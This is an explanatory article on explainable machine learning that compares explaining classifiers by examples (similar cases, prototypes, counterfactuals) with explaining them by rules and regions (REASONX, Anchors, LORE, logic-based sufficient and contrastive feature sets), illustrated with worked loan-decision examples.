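# Explaining a machine-learning model by examples or by rules and regions: what each can tell a user

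## What is the difference between explaining by examples and explaining by description?

Research on explainable artificial intelligence tries to give people reasons for what a trained machine-learning model does. Many of its methods score how much each piece of input information mattered. Another family of methods explains by example, showing the user either a past case that resembles their own or a slightly altered case that gets a different answer. A third explains by description, stating the conditions under which the model gives an answer, such as "every applicant with an income below 30,000". Computer scientists with a background in logic call such descriptions *intensional*. *REASONX*, by Laura State, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini (2026), presents an explanation tool of the same name that works with intensional descriptions throughout.

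### Classifiers, trees and black boxes

Both families explain classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes. For example, a bank might use one to decide on loans. The classifier receives three facts about each applicant, called features (age, yearly income and existing debt), and returns "grant" or "refuse". Every combination of values the features could take is a possible input, even if no such applicant exists, and the input space is the set of all possible inputs. With three numerical features, this space can be pictured as a room in which each applicant is a point, and every point has one of two colours, depending on the classifier's answer.

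*Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory* (2024) defines a classifier as a total mapping from data points to classes, so it assigns a class to every data point, including those nobody has seen. An instance is a conjunction of statements in which each feature appears exactly once, such as "age is 27, income is 25,000, and debt is 4,000." A rule has the form φ ⇒ ψ, where φ is a formula about features and ψ is a formula about classes. Unlike an instance, φ need not mention every feature.

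A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests. The imaginary bank's tree first tests whether income is below 30,000 and, if so, refuses the loan. Otherwise, it refuses the loan if debt is 10,000 or more and grants it if not. It never tests age. Each of the three paths from the first test to an answer is a conjunction of conditions, such as "income at least 30,000 and debt at least 10,000". The set of all inputs that satisfy a path's conditions is a region. *Reason to explain* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2023) shows such regions for an artificial data set with two features and 2,000 cases. The path of one chosen case marked out a single region around it, while the inputs with the other answer lay in three separate regions.

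Decision trees are easy to read only while they are small. Neural networks and large ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees, are called black boxes because they are too complex for anyone to read the reasons for their outputs directly. A common workaround is to train a simple model, called a surrogate, to copy the black box, and then explain the surrogate instead. The surrogate is often a decision tree.

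### Extension and intension

The extension of a term is the set of things it covers, and its intension is the condition a thing must meet to be covered. For "prime number below ten", the extension is 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the intension is being a whole number greater than 1 and less than 10 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. With the list, a person can look up whether 7 belongs. Checking the condition takes a small calculation, but if the limit rises, a person can apply the same test to numbers past ten, which the list doesn't include.

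The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* traces the distinction between intension (unrelated to "intention") and extension through several pairs of terms. John Stuart Mill wrote of connotation and denotation, Gottlob Frege of *Sinn* and *Bedeutung* (usually "sense" and "reference" in English), and Rudolf Carnap of intension and extension.

Database researchers adopted the terms for a practical purpose. In *Using Integrity Constraints to Provide Intensional Answers to Relational Queries*, Motro (1989) considers a request to a personnel database for everyone in the design department. The extensional answer is four names: Betty, Harry, Mary and Tom. The intensional answer consists of general statements, such as that all the employees retrieved earn at least $30,000 and that all employees in researcher positions are among them. Earning at least $30,000 is a necessary condition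 for being on the list, though people in other departments may earn that much too. Holding a researcher position is a sufficient condition, though some people on the list hold other positions.

De Giacomo's *Intensional Query Answering* follows earlier work, including that of Pirotte, Roelants and Zimanyi (1991), in reserving the term "intensional answer" for sufficient conditions. One example is a query for papers that earn their authors a bonus of 100 or more. The answer gives four conditions, each sufficient on its own: the paper appeared at a conference sponsored by the ACM, at one sponsored by the IEEE (both are professional societies), at one that accepts at most a fifth of submissions, or in a journal. Together they cover every paper that qualifies. Rules that explain a classifier also give sufficient conditions. For example, the rule "If income is below 30,000, refuse" allows refusals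 on other grounds.

Lists are even more limited with real numbers, because a region then usually contains infinitely many points. In *Constraint Query Languages*, Kanellakis, Kuper and Revesz (1992) addressed this by generalising the basic database entry from a row of fixed values to a conjunction of constraints. A database can then store an infinite collection by storing the formula that defines it. Van den Bussche's *Constraint databases*, a tutorial based on a 1999 talk, gives the example of the even integers: all x for which some y satisfies x = y + y. An ordinary table is a special case, in which a row for John, aged 30, becomes the formula "name = John and age = 30".

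State and colleagues apply this to the inputs of a classifier. They describe a fully specified case with one equality for each feature, such as age = 20. Replacing that equality with age ≥ 20, or dropping it, gives a partly specified case, which covers many inputs. On this view, examples and descriptions lie on one scale, and a single point is the narrowest description.

### Scope and form

The more familiar labels in this literature, "local" and "global", describe an explanation's scope, which can be one prediction, a group of cases, or the whole model. Examples and descriptions differ in form, meaning whether the explanation consists of points or conditions. Either form can be used at any scope, as the imaginary bank's classifier shows.

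| | Points | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **One prediction** | One similar case: an earlier applicant with an income of 26,000 and a debt of 3,500, whom the bank also refused | A rule for this applicant: income below 30,000, therefore "refuse" |
| **Whole model** | A set of prototypes: a handful of typical applicants, each with the answer they got | A rule list: if income is below 30,000, refuse; otherwise, if debt is 10,000 or more, refuse; otherwise grant |

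Methods exist for every cell. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey, covers the column of points. It describes similar examples for explaining a single query, prototypes for global explanations, and influential instances, the training cases that most affected the model, for either scope. For the conditions, *Beyond Attribution* (2024) describes Anchors and LORE, two methods that explain single predictions. Both learn sufficient conditions for the model's answer, and LORE adds counterfactuals, which are changed cases that get a different answer. GLocalX, which appears in State and colleagues' comparison of methods, returns sets of rules for a whole model.

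A group of cases can also be specified by examples or by description. A bank could list the 400 applicants in the group or write "applicants aged 20 or over".

Some surveys separate the two distinctions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, has separate categories for scope and output format, and *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) states that each type of explanation can be local or global. Others mix them. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Anchors under "example-based methods", with prototypes and counterfactuals, although Anchors returns if-then rules. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) has a similar grouping. These surveys probably mistake a local explanation for an example, because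 Anchors starts from one case.

The term "instance-level" makes it easy to mistake any explanation of one prediction for an explanation by example. Many authors use it, or a similar term, for both; *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) uses "instance explanation" this way. In the narrower sense, which is more useful for a contrast with intensional explanation, an instance-level explanation uses fully specified inputs, such as a similar past case or a changed version of the current one. A rule that explains the prediction for one applicant is local, but it is not instance-level in this sense.

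### A cup of water

State and colleagues introduce their approach with the example of a cup of water in a room at T1 degrees Celsius. A heater adds T2 degrees. A small decision tree classifies the water as "liquid" when T1 + T2 is strictly between 0 and 100 and as "not liquid" otherwise.

Suppose that T1 = −10 and T2 = 20. The sum is 10, so the answer is "liquid". The tree's path gives the rule that explains this answer: if 0 < T1 + T2 < 100, then "liquid". The rule explains a single point, (−10, 20), by stating a condition that the point satisfies.

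Now suppose that the user knows only that T1 = −10. The heater could be at any setting, so the tree has no single prediction to offer. It still fixes the answer for every setting, and the ranges follow from substitution. Putting −10 into the rule gives

0 < −10 + T2 < 100,

and adding 10 throughout gives

10 < T2 < 110.

The water is liquid for any T2 in that range, and not liquid when T2 ≤ 10 or T2 ≥ 110. The paper prints the last bound as 100, which must be a mistake, because at T2 = 105 the water would be at 95 degrees and the printed ranges would count it as both liquid and not liquid.

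A user who had only instance-level explanations could try heater settings one by one. Settings of 20, 60 and 105 would be classified as "liquid", and 5 and 120 as "not liquid". The user would then know that the answer changes between 5 and 20 and again between 105 and 120. More trials would narrow these ranges but not give the exact boundaries. The derivation gives both boundaries exactly because it works on the condition itself. REASONX automates such derivations for larger trees through a query language over linear constraints.

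### Conditions that agree on every recorded case

A harder case for the definition of an intensional explanation arises when different conditions pick out the same data. Suppose the imaginary bank's records hold four past applicants, all with small debts. The bank refused two of them, aged 24 and 29, who earn 22,000 and 27,000. It gave loans to the other two, aged 41 and 52, who earn 38,000 and 45,000. "Income below 30,000" and "age under 35" both pick out the refused pair. The two conditions therefore have the same extension over these records, and the four cases alone can't show which one the model applies. A new applicant aged 27, with an income of 50,000 and no debt, separates the two conditions. The tree grants this loan, but anyone who had settled on the age condition would expect a refusal.

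These are two different explanations, and only one of them is true of the model. An intensional explanation covers every input that meets its conditions, so two conditions can agree on the training cases and still differ. In Carnap's account of intension, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, "human" and "featherless biped" have different intensions because they apply to the same creatures in fact but would not in some other possible situations. For a classifier, inputs that nobody has submitted yet play roughly the same part as those other situations.

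The case also shows how a description can mislead. According to *Beyond Attribution*, sufficient conditions help users anticipate a model's behaviour on unseen inputs. But the conditions must be true of the model, and "age under 35" is not, even though it fits the records perfectly. The four recorded cases cannot mislead in quite the same way, because they include no prediction about a fifth, and a user who generalises from them does so at their own risk. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) criticises examples instead, comparing explanation by changed cases to a physics that collected such cases and never looked for the governing equation.

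Constraint-based work treats two conditions as the same if they agree on all possible inputs. For example, when T1 is fixed at −10, "0 < T1 + T2 < 100" and "10 < T2 < 110" cover exactly the same heater settings. State and colleagues give another example, in which x1 = 2, x2 = 2 and a tree tests whether x1 + x2 < 5. They treat "x1 = 2, x2 = 2 and x1 + x2 < 5" as equal to the shorter "x1 = 2 and x2 = 2", because 2 + 2 is less than 5.

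The constraint-based usage of "intension" matches Carnap's, which gives the same intension to conditions that coincide in every possible state. It is looser than Frege's notion of sense, because for Frege logically equivalent sentences can differ in sense. It is also looser than the usage in much current philosophy, where distinctions finer than necessary equivalence are called *hyperintensional*.

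Even when two descriptions are equivalent, the choice between them seems to matter for explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) lists explanation among the candidates for areas where such distinctions count. It also gives an example from the psychology of framing, in which people are more likely to believe in a good outcome when told of a 40% chance of success than when told of a 60% chance of failure. In the water example, "0 < T1 + T2 < 100" refers to the freezing and boiling points of water, while "10 < T2 < 110" is more useful to someone controlling the heater. In the example with the 2s, the simplification deletes "x1 + x2 < 5", the one condition that explains the answer. State and colleagues keep it by taking the explanatory rule from the tree's path.

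### How far the intensional level sets REASONX apart

State, Ruggieri and Turini (2023), in *Declarative Reasoning on Explanations Using Constraint Logic Programming*, claimed that their tool is unique compared with the instance-level approaches in common use. They attributed this to its reasoning over linear constraints, its use of background knowledge (facts or requirements that bear on a decision but don't appear in the data) and its interaction with users "at a high abstraction and intensional level".

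If "instance-level" covers every explanation of a single prediction, that claim cannot rest on the intensional form of the output, because Anchors (2018) and LORE (2019) both return rules for single predictions. Six of the sixteen other methods compared in the 2026 paper output rules of some kind. The claim is better supported if it concerns the case that the user submits. REASONX is the only method in the comparison marked as handling partly specified information, although its own developers made the table and marked the category as not applicable to several of the rule-based methods. The 2023 paper already included an example in which the user states only that a person is 30 and has a capital loss of at least 1,000. In the 2026 paper, the developers explicitly make this distinction, writing that work on local and group explanations treats instances as points and groups as sets of points,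 whereas REASONX accepts a description in place of the point.

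## What does an example show a user, and what does it leave open?

A bank could explain a refusal with a similar past case, a prototype, an influential training case or a counterfactual. These examples support different conclusions because the methods that produce them search for different things.

### How a method picks its examples

The simplest method retrieves the training case nearest to the one in question, usually by Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their features. Distance between inputs reveals little about the model. It would give the same neighbours for two models trained on the same records, even if one ignored income and the other depended only on income. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* credits Caruana and colleagues with measuring distance instead in the last hidden layer of a neural network, the list of numbers the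 network computes just before its answer. Inputs that look different can lie close together there. Even then, if the object in question and its neighbour are both red and round, a user may think the colour matters when the model depends on the shape.

Kim and colleagues (2016) built MMD-critic, a widely used method for finding prototypes. As *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes it, the search starts with an empty list, tries every data point, and adds the one that most reduces the maximum mean discrepancy. The square of this measure is the average similarity among the prototypes, minus twice the average similarity between prototypes and data points, plus the average similarity among the data points. The middle term draws prototypes towards crowded parts of the data, and the first term keeps them from all ending up in the same one.

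MMD-critic also returns "criticisms", which are cases from parts of the data that the prototypes represent badly. According to *SAMOSA* (2025), people in a pilot study by Kim and colleagues classified new items most accurately when they saw both prototypes and criticisms. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) applies the method to CIFAR, a collection of small labelled photographs. Many of the criticisms for the "plane" class show planes on white backgrounds, which suggests that most planes in the collection are in the sky. The survey concludes that the sky is important for the class. The method's output can't establish this, because the search works on the data and need not use any classifier, although the sky may well be important to a classifier trained on these photographs.

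An influential case is a training case whose removal would noticeably change the model's predictions. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* traces the idea to Cook's deletion diagnostics, which remove one case, refit the model and measure how far its predictions move. Doing this for every case takes a lot of computation with a large model, so newer methods estimate the change without retraining. Suppose the imaginary bank's tree put its income threshold at 30,000 because that is midway between a refused applicant on 29,000 and an accepted one on 31,000. If the next-highest refused applicant earned 25,000, deleting the applicant on 29,000 would move the threshold to 28,000, and an applicant on 28,500 with little debt would now get the loan. The deleted case helps to explain where the threshold came from, but a user who sees only that case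 still doesn't know what the threshold is.

A counterfactual can also come from the training data, as the nearest recorded case with a different answer (the "nearest unlike neighbour"), but more often a program constructs it.

### The formula for a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote the construction as an optimisation problem:

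arg min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual case and x′ is a candidate counterfactual. The trained model f, with its weights held fixed, gives the candidate a score f(x′), and y′ is the score the applicant wants. The squared term is zero when f(x′) equals y′ and grows with the gap between them. The term d(x, x′) is the distance between the candidate and the actual case. "Arg min" means that the formula returns the best x′, not the value it achieves.

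The number λ sets how heavily the search penalizes missing the target relative to moving away from x. When λ is small, the candidate with the lowest total penalty barely differs from x and misses the target. The program therefore solves for x′, raises λ, and solves again until the score is close enough to y′. The search works like ordinary training, except that it adjusts the data and keeps the weights fixed. It can also get stuck at a candidate that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result.

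For the distance they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where the sum runs over the features k. MAD is the median absolute deviation: find the feature's median, work out how far each case in the data lies from it, and take the median of those distances. If the MAD is 10,000 for income and 2,000 for savings, an extra 5,000 of income costs 0.5 and an extra 5,000 of savings costs 2.5. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

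A counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then asked what changes to these inputs would give each of five students an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Under plain squared distance, with race restricted to its two recorded values, the counterfactual was an impossible grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. Under the MAD-weighted distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9. For the same student and network, changing the distance shifted the emphasis from grades to the exam.

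For the two black students, the MAD-weighted counterfactuals changed race to white and raised the exam score. For the three white students, they left race unchanged, although the same network produced all five predictions. Wachter and colleagues rightly conclude that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

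### One pair of cases, three rules

The bank's four past records fitted both an income rule and an age rule, and a counterfactual also fits more than one rule. Suppose a lender considers only income and savings, both in tens of thousands. It refuses an applicant with an income of 2 and savings of 2, and explains that the applicant would have got the loan with savings of 3. At least three rules fit both cases, but they give different decisions for other applicants.

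| Grant the loan if... | (2, 2) | (2, 3) | (5, 1) | (1, 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| savings are at least 3 | refuse | grant | refuse | grant |
| income plus savings is at least 5 | refuse | grant | grant | refuse |
| income times savings is at least 6 | refuse | grant | refuse | refuse |

Income plays no part in the first rule but matters in the other two, even though the counterfactual leaves it at 2. Under the sum rule, (3, 2) would have been an equally close counterfactual, and an applicant shown it would probably have blamed a low income. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) uses the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where one prediction has several counterfactuals, each suggesting a different reason for it.

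Two more queries tell the three rules apart. If the lender grants (5, 1), only the sum rule remains. If it refuses (5, 1) and grants (1, 3.5), only the savings rule remains. If it refuses both, only the product rule remains. But this works only because there were just three candidates. The rule "income at least 2 and savings at least 3" gives the same four answers as the product rule. To separate those two, the user needs a fifth query, such as (3, 2), which the product rule grants and the new rule refuses.

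After any finite number of queries, more than one rule fits all the answers. If one rule fits, so does a copy of it that reverses the verdict on a single applicant nobody has asked about. Most rules made this way are silly, and a sensible user would dismiss them, but only by assuming something about how lenders behave that the examples didn't show.

A user who can make such assumptions can learn a lot from a few examples. If the user knows that the rule is a minimum on savings alone, the original pair places the minimum above 2 and no higher than 3. Each query at the midpoint halves the interval, so ten queries locate the minimum to within about 0.001. If the user knows that the boundary is a straight line, two exact points on it determine the line.

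A weaker assumption is that more income or more savings never turns a grant into a refusal. A user can then infer from the accepted case that everyone with an income of at least 2 and savings of at least 3 gets a loan, and from the refused case that everyone with at most 2 of each is refused. But (5, 1) and (1, 3.5) lie outside both regions, so this assumption isn't enough to choose between the three rules.

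A user also learns more from a counterfactual if they know it is the closest one. Suppose the lender guarantees that no acceptable case is nearer to (2, 2) than (2, 3), where distance is the sum of the changes in income and savings. The product rule would accept (2.45, 2.45), since 2.45 × 2.45 is just over 6, and that case is nearer because its changes add up to 0.9 instead of 1. The guarantee eliminates the product rule but not the other two. Few applicants could reason this way in practice, because they would need to know the distance measure, and a search that can get stuck can't guarantee that it has found the closest case.

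### Where examples have the advantage

An example is easy to check because it covers only one input. Anyone with access to the lender's model can submit (2, 3) and see whether it approves the loan. One query can't confirm the rule "savings at least 3", because the rule covers infinitely many possible applicants.

Retrieved examples are also real cases from the training data. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* argues that this makes them plausible by definition, and that retrieving them doesn't require a second model to explain the first. A retrieved case could never have an impossible grade average such as 8.4. Where the data are sparse, though, the nearest real case may be too different from the one being explained to be of much use.

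Examples suit images especially well because most people can compare two photographs at a glance, but would find a condition on thousands of pixel values meaningless. Constructed counterfactuals carry a risk that real photographs avoid. Wachter and colleagues point out that changes barely visible to a person can move an image into a different class, and they want more research before anyone relies on counterfactuals for such data.

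Examples can also show the user what a classifier has confused an input with, as when the nearest neighbours of a husky photograph are five wolves. According to *Cases are King*, by Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, a study by Kenny and Keane with 184 participants found that explanation by example mainly affected how people understood misclassifications. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, by Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, presents an interface for heart traces that displays a trace's nearest neighbours and also lets the user edit the trace and watch the output change.

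### What people make of different kinds of example

Studies that compare one kind of example with another suggest that users don't always notice the differences between methods. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, interviewed 32 laypeople about mock-up explanations for four tasks, including pricing a house and identifying a bird. Most treated "typical" examples as merely similar ones, and so missed what a prototype shows about its class. Similar examples confused people when they came with different predictions. Participants found counterfactuals the most direct guide to raising a house's price, but one feared that in the bird task they would fix the wrong features in memory. The mock-ups didn't come from working explanation methods, so the interviews are better evidence of how people read each format than of how well it works.

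A much larger study used QuickDraw, an online game in which people draw an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, gave 1,150 users one of two kinds of explanation, both made of drawings from the network's training set. "Normative" explanations showed what the intended object normally looks like to the network. If the object was an avocado, the example used in Microsoft's *Image recognition*, users saw drawings from which the network had learned to recognise avocados. "Comparative" explanations showed drawings of other objects that resembled the user's attempt.

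When the network failed to recognise a drawing, users who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. Comparative examples didn't always improve opinions of the system. Cai and colleagues suggest this was because the examples sometimes exposed its limitations and surprised people. These results measure how people felt about the system, and since the network had just failed, a lower opinion of its ability may have been more accurate.

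Gates and colleagues found something similar with a system that predicts whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. The system uses 85 real cases, described by gender, frame size, amount drunk, meal and duration. Eighty-nine people each judged 12 predictions, three with each of four kinds of explanation: the nearest case alone, the nearest case with a table of similarities, the nearest case with the same information as text, or the nearest case over the limit beside the nearest case under it. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether it was good, whether it was convincing, and whether it led them to trust future decisions.

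The paired presentation came last on all three measures, although the researchers had expected the opposite case to help people judge how far the precedent applied. On goodness it scored about 0.4 points below the table, though no presentation had a negative average rating. Neither adding similarity information to the nearest case nor changing how the system retrieved the case made a significant difference.

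Opposite cases may still be useful explanations, even if they lower users' confidence. Gates and colleagues deliberately chose the 12 cases so that the system would get about half of them wrong, and they didn't tell participants which, so lower confidence might have been appropriate. The study can't settle this, because it collected ratings and didn't test whether people could spot the wrong predictions. Its findings may also not apply to other users or less familiar subjects, because about 90% of the participants had a background in science or engineering, and nearly everyone has some intuition about drinking.

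### Working from a similar case to the present one

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, measured accuracy as well as opinion. They adapted a method from property valuation, in which an appraiser takes recent sales of similar houses, called comparables, and adjusts each price for how that house differs from the one being valued. Their explanation tool starts from a real comparable and changes one attribute at a time until it matches the house being valued, recording how the model's estimate changes at each step.

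In one illustration, a comparable house sold for $600,000. The tool subtracts $76,800 for reducing its living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet, adds $2,800 for raising its condition from 3 to 4, and adds $44,800 for moving it from 2.39 to 2.34 miles from downtown. The adjusted price is about $570,700. A second comparable goes from $710,000 to $662,300. The tool weights the two adjusted prices by each comparable's similarity to the house being valued, 46% and 54%, for an average of $620,200. With the same weights, the unadjusted prices would have given $659,400.

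An algorithm chooses the steps by minimising a sum of penalties. The first penalty is for departing from the model's predictions. The others are for making many changes, changing an attribute more than once, reversing direction, and taking steps of unequal size. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that making a trace easier to read makes it somewhat less accurate. In their illustration, for example, the steps for the first comparable add up to about −$29,300, while the model's predictions for the two houses differ by −$49,800. The trace still gives the user something specific to question, such as why 0.05 miles, or about 80 metres, should be worth $44,800.

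The order of the steps can matter too. If a value equals income times savings, raising both from 2 to 3 adds 5 in total. Income accounts for 2 of that and savings for 3 if income changes first, but income accounts for 3 and savings for 2 if savings changes first. A trace therefore divides the difference between two cases along one route, and another route could divide it differently.

In the main experiment, 330 online participants estimated either house prices or salaries. Each saw comparables in one of four formats: alone, with a linear regression fitted to them, with straight-line adjustments, or with traces. The number of comparables varied from one to four. For each case, participants gave a range they were 90% confident contained the true value.

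Participants with traces made significantly smaller errors than the rest and gave narrower ranges. The regression and the straight-line adjustments did not significantly improve on comparables alone. Error fell when participants had two comparables instead of one, and rose again between three and four. Yet ratings of helpfulness and ease of use hardly differed between the formats, which is a reason for caution about studies that collect only ratings. Participants estimated the true price or salary, not the model's answer, so the experiment shows that traces helped them with that task but not whether they could have predicted what the model would do with a new house.

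In a smaller study of 25 students, some found the expanded traces overwhelming and kept them closed. Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five property professionals, who liked changing one attribute at a time because it matched their own practice. One objected that the houses in between have never been sold, so they have no market price, and that basing each adjustment on the one before could add uncertainty to the valuation.

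## How are rules and regions worked out from a model?

A rule covers too many inputs to check one at a time, so some methods run the model on a large sample of generated inputs and look for conditions under which its answer rarely changes. Other methods translate the model into formulas and prove that its answer can't change while the conditions hold.

To compare the two approaches, suppose a lender uses a small model that approves a loan if the applicant either has an income of at least 3 and a debt of at most 2 (both in tens of thousands) or has a guarantor, who promises to repay if the borrower doesn't. An applicant with an income of 5, a debt of 1 and no guarantor gets the loan.

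### Anchors: rules that nearly always hold

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a rule that nearly always predicts the model's answer. Write f for the model, x for the case to explain, and A for a rule whose conditions x meets. The rule is an anchor if

E[1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0] ≥ τ, with z drawn from D(z | A).

Here D is a procedure that generates variations on x, and D(z | A) limits the variations to those that meet A's conditions. The left-hand side is the rule's precision, the share of those variations for which the model gives the same answer as it does for x. Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold τ at 0.95. For tabular data, they hold the features in A fixed and sample the rest of the row as a block from a validation set. A rule's coverage is the probability that an unrestricted variation meets its conditions. Among rules that meet the precision threshold,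 they prefer the one with the largest coverage.

The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of conditions, so the search starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition at a time, always one that is true of x. At each stage it must find the most precise candidates, and every sample requires a call to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision and samples only from the candidate with the highest estimate and the rival with the highest upper bound, until the rival can't be better by more than a set tolerance.

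The method keeps ten candidate rules at each stage, because a search that kept only one could not undo a bad choice. It discards any candidate that covers less than the best anchor found so far, since adding conditions cannot increase coverage. Each explanation in the paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes to compute.

In the loan example, the search might start with "income at least 3". Suppose 4% of the variations that meet this condition have a debt above 2 and no guarantor. The model refuses those and approves the rest, so the rule's precision is 96%. The search accepts the rule once it has enough samples to establish with high confidence that the precision exceeds 95%. It chooses this rule over "income at least 3 and debt at most 2", which has no exceptions but covers fewer applicants. Yet the model would refuse someone with an income of 5, a debt of 4 and no guarantor, even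 though the rule covers them. If more of the high earners in the validation set had large debts, the anchor for the same applicant and the same model would have to include debt. An anchor therefore depends on a population of inputs as well as on the model, and a user who doesn't know the population can't tell where the exceptions are.

Anchors also become very narrow near the model's decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whom a model rated 57% likely to earn more than $50,000. His anchor needed nine conditions, including his race, occupation, marital status and age band, although his record held only 12 facts. A user can infer that almost any change to the record might alter the prediction, but learns very little about the model's predictions for other people.

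### LORE: a small tree around one case

An anchor gives conditions for the model's answer but not for a different one. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) presents LORE, which gets both kinds of condition from a surrogate decision tree that copies the black box only near one case. LORE relies on even a very complicated decision boundary often being simple over a short distance.

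LORE has to create this neighbourhood, since it doesn't assume access to the training data. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search modelled on evolution. The search starts with copies of the case x. In each generation it selects the candidates with the highest scores, swaps some feature values between pairs of them, and changes other values at random. The score of a candidate z is

fitness(z) = [1 if z gets the same answer as x] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [1 if z = x],

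where d is a distance between 0 and 1 and each bracket is 0 if its condition fails. The best candidates therefore lie close to x and share its answer without being identical to it. A second run rewards a different answer instead. After ten generations, each run supplies half of the neighbourhood, so the tree has plenty of inputs from both sides of the boundary.

LORE then trains a decision tree on these inputs, using the black box's answers as labels. Guidotti and colleagues illustrate the next step with a 22-year-old clerk who has an income of 800 and doesn't get a loan. The clerk's path through the tree gives the factual rule: if age is at most 25, the job is clerk and income is at most 900, refuse the loan. For each of the four paths that end in "grant", LORE counts the conditions the clerk fails.

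| Path ending in "grant" | Conditions the clerk fails |
|---|---|
| Age at most 25, clerk, income above 900 | 1 |
| Age above 17 and at most 25, other job | 1 |
| Age above 25, income at most 1,500, other job | 2 |
| Age above 25, income above 1,500 | 2 |

The paths with the lowest count become the counterfactual rules. (The paper prints "deny" as their conclusion, an obvious slip for "grant".) Each rule describes a counterfactual region, so the clerk learns that any income above 900 would be enough, if the tree is right. LORE can also turn a region into a single counterfactual by moving the failed feature just past its bound, here to an income slightly above 900. The count doesn't include the size of a change, so a path that required an income above 9,000 would have ranked just as high.

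LORE's rules are always true of the tree, but they may not be true of the model, which the tree only approximates. Guidotti and colleagues compared their local trees with a single tree trained on all the test cases, using F1 (maximum 1) to measure agreement with the black-box models. On a data set of 1,000 German borrowers, the local trees scored 0.988 and the single tree scored 0.571. On records of American defendants, the local trees scored 0.992 and the single tree scored 0.935. The local trees for the defendants were also shallower, with an average depth of fewer than 5 levels, compared with 12 for the single tree.

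This comparison favours the local trees, because it scores each tree on the inputs that trained it, and the black box is easier to copy in a neighbourhood than across a whole data set. A better measure is how often a tree agrees with the black box on the case it has to explain. For the German borrowers, LORE's local trees agreed 92.5% of the time and the single tree 88%. LORE's neighbourhoods are also partly random, so two runs can produce different rules for the same person.

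Anchors divides numerical features into bands before it starts. LORE's rules instead use the split conditions from its decision tree, according to *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018).

### Proving that some features are enough

Anchors and LORE only need the model's answers. A proof needs the model itself, because a solver has to reason about every possible input at once. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, defines what such a proof has to establish. Let κ be the classifier, v the case to explain, and c = κ(v) the model's answer. A set of features S is sufficient if

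for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c.

A set of features C is contrastive if

there is an input x such that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside C, and κ(x) ≠ c.

Both definitions also require the set to be minimal, meaning it stops qualifying if any feature is removed. Researchers call minimal sufficient sets "abductive explanations" and minimal contrastive sets "contrastive explanations". A minimal set isn't necessarily the smallest, because one case can have several minimal sets of different sizes.

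In the loan example, an income of 5 and a debt of 1 guarantee approval with or without a guarantor. The income alone doesn't guarantee it, because the debt could be 3, and the debt alone doesn't either, because the income could be 2. The only sufficient set is therefore {income, debt}. Lowering the income to 2 is enough to change the answer, and so is raising the debt to 3, but adding a guarantor isn't, so the contrastive sets are {income} and {debt}.

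Each kind of set can be worked out from the other. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one element from each. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) reports that recent work building on Reiter's research has proved that the sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and vice versa. In the example, a set that hits both {income} and {debt} must contain both features, so the only minimal hitting set is {income, debt}. In the other direction, either feature alone hits {income, debt}, so the minimal hitting sets are {income} and {debt}.

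A sufficient set S must share at least one feature with every contrastive set C. If it didn't, someone could change the answer by altering the features in C while keeping every feature in S fixed, so S wouldn't be sufficient. Conversely, a set S that shares a feature with every contrastive set must be sufficient. If it weren't, some change to the features outside S would alter the answer, so those features would include a contrastive set that has nothing in common with S.

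The duality is more informative when more than one set of features is sufficient for the same answer. Suppose a second applicant has the same income and debt as the first, and also a guarantor. This applicant has two sufficient sets, {guarantor} and {income, debt}. The contrastive sets are {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, debt}, so changing only one feature cannot lead the model to refuse the loan.

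To find one sufficient set, a program starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time. Each time, a solver checks whether any input that matches the remaining fixed values gets a different answer. If one does, the program fixes the feature again; otherwise the feature stays free. For the second applicant, freeing the guarantor first leads to {income, debt}, while freeing income first leads to {guarantor}. Both explanations are correct, but a user who sees only one could easily think it is the only reason for the approval.

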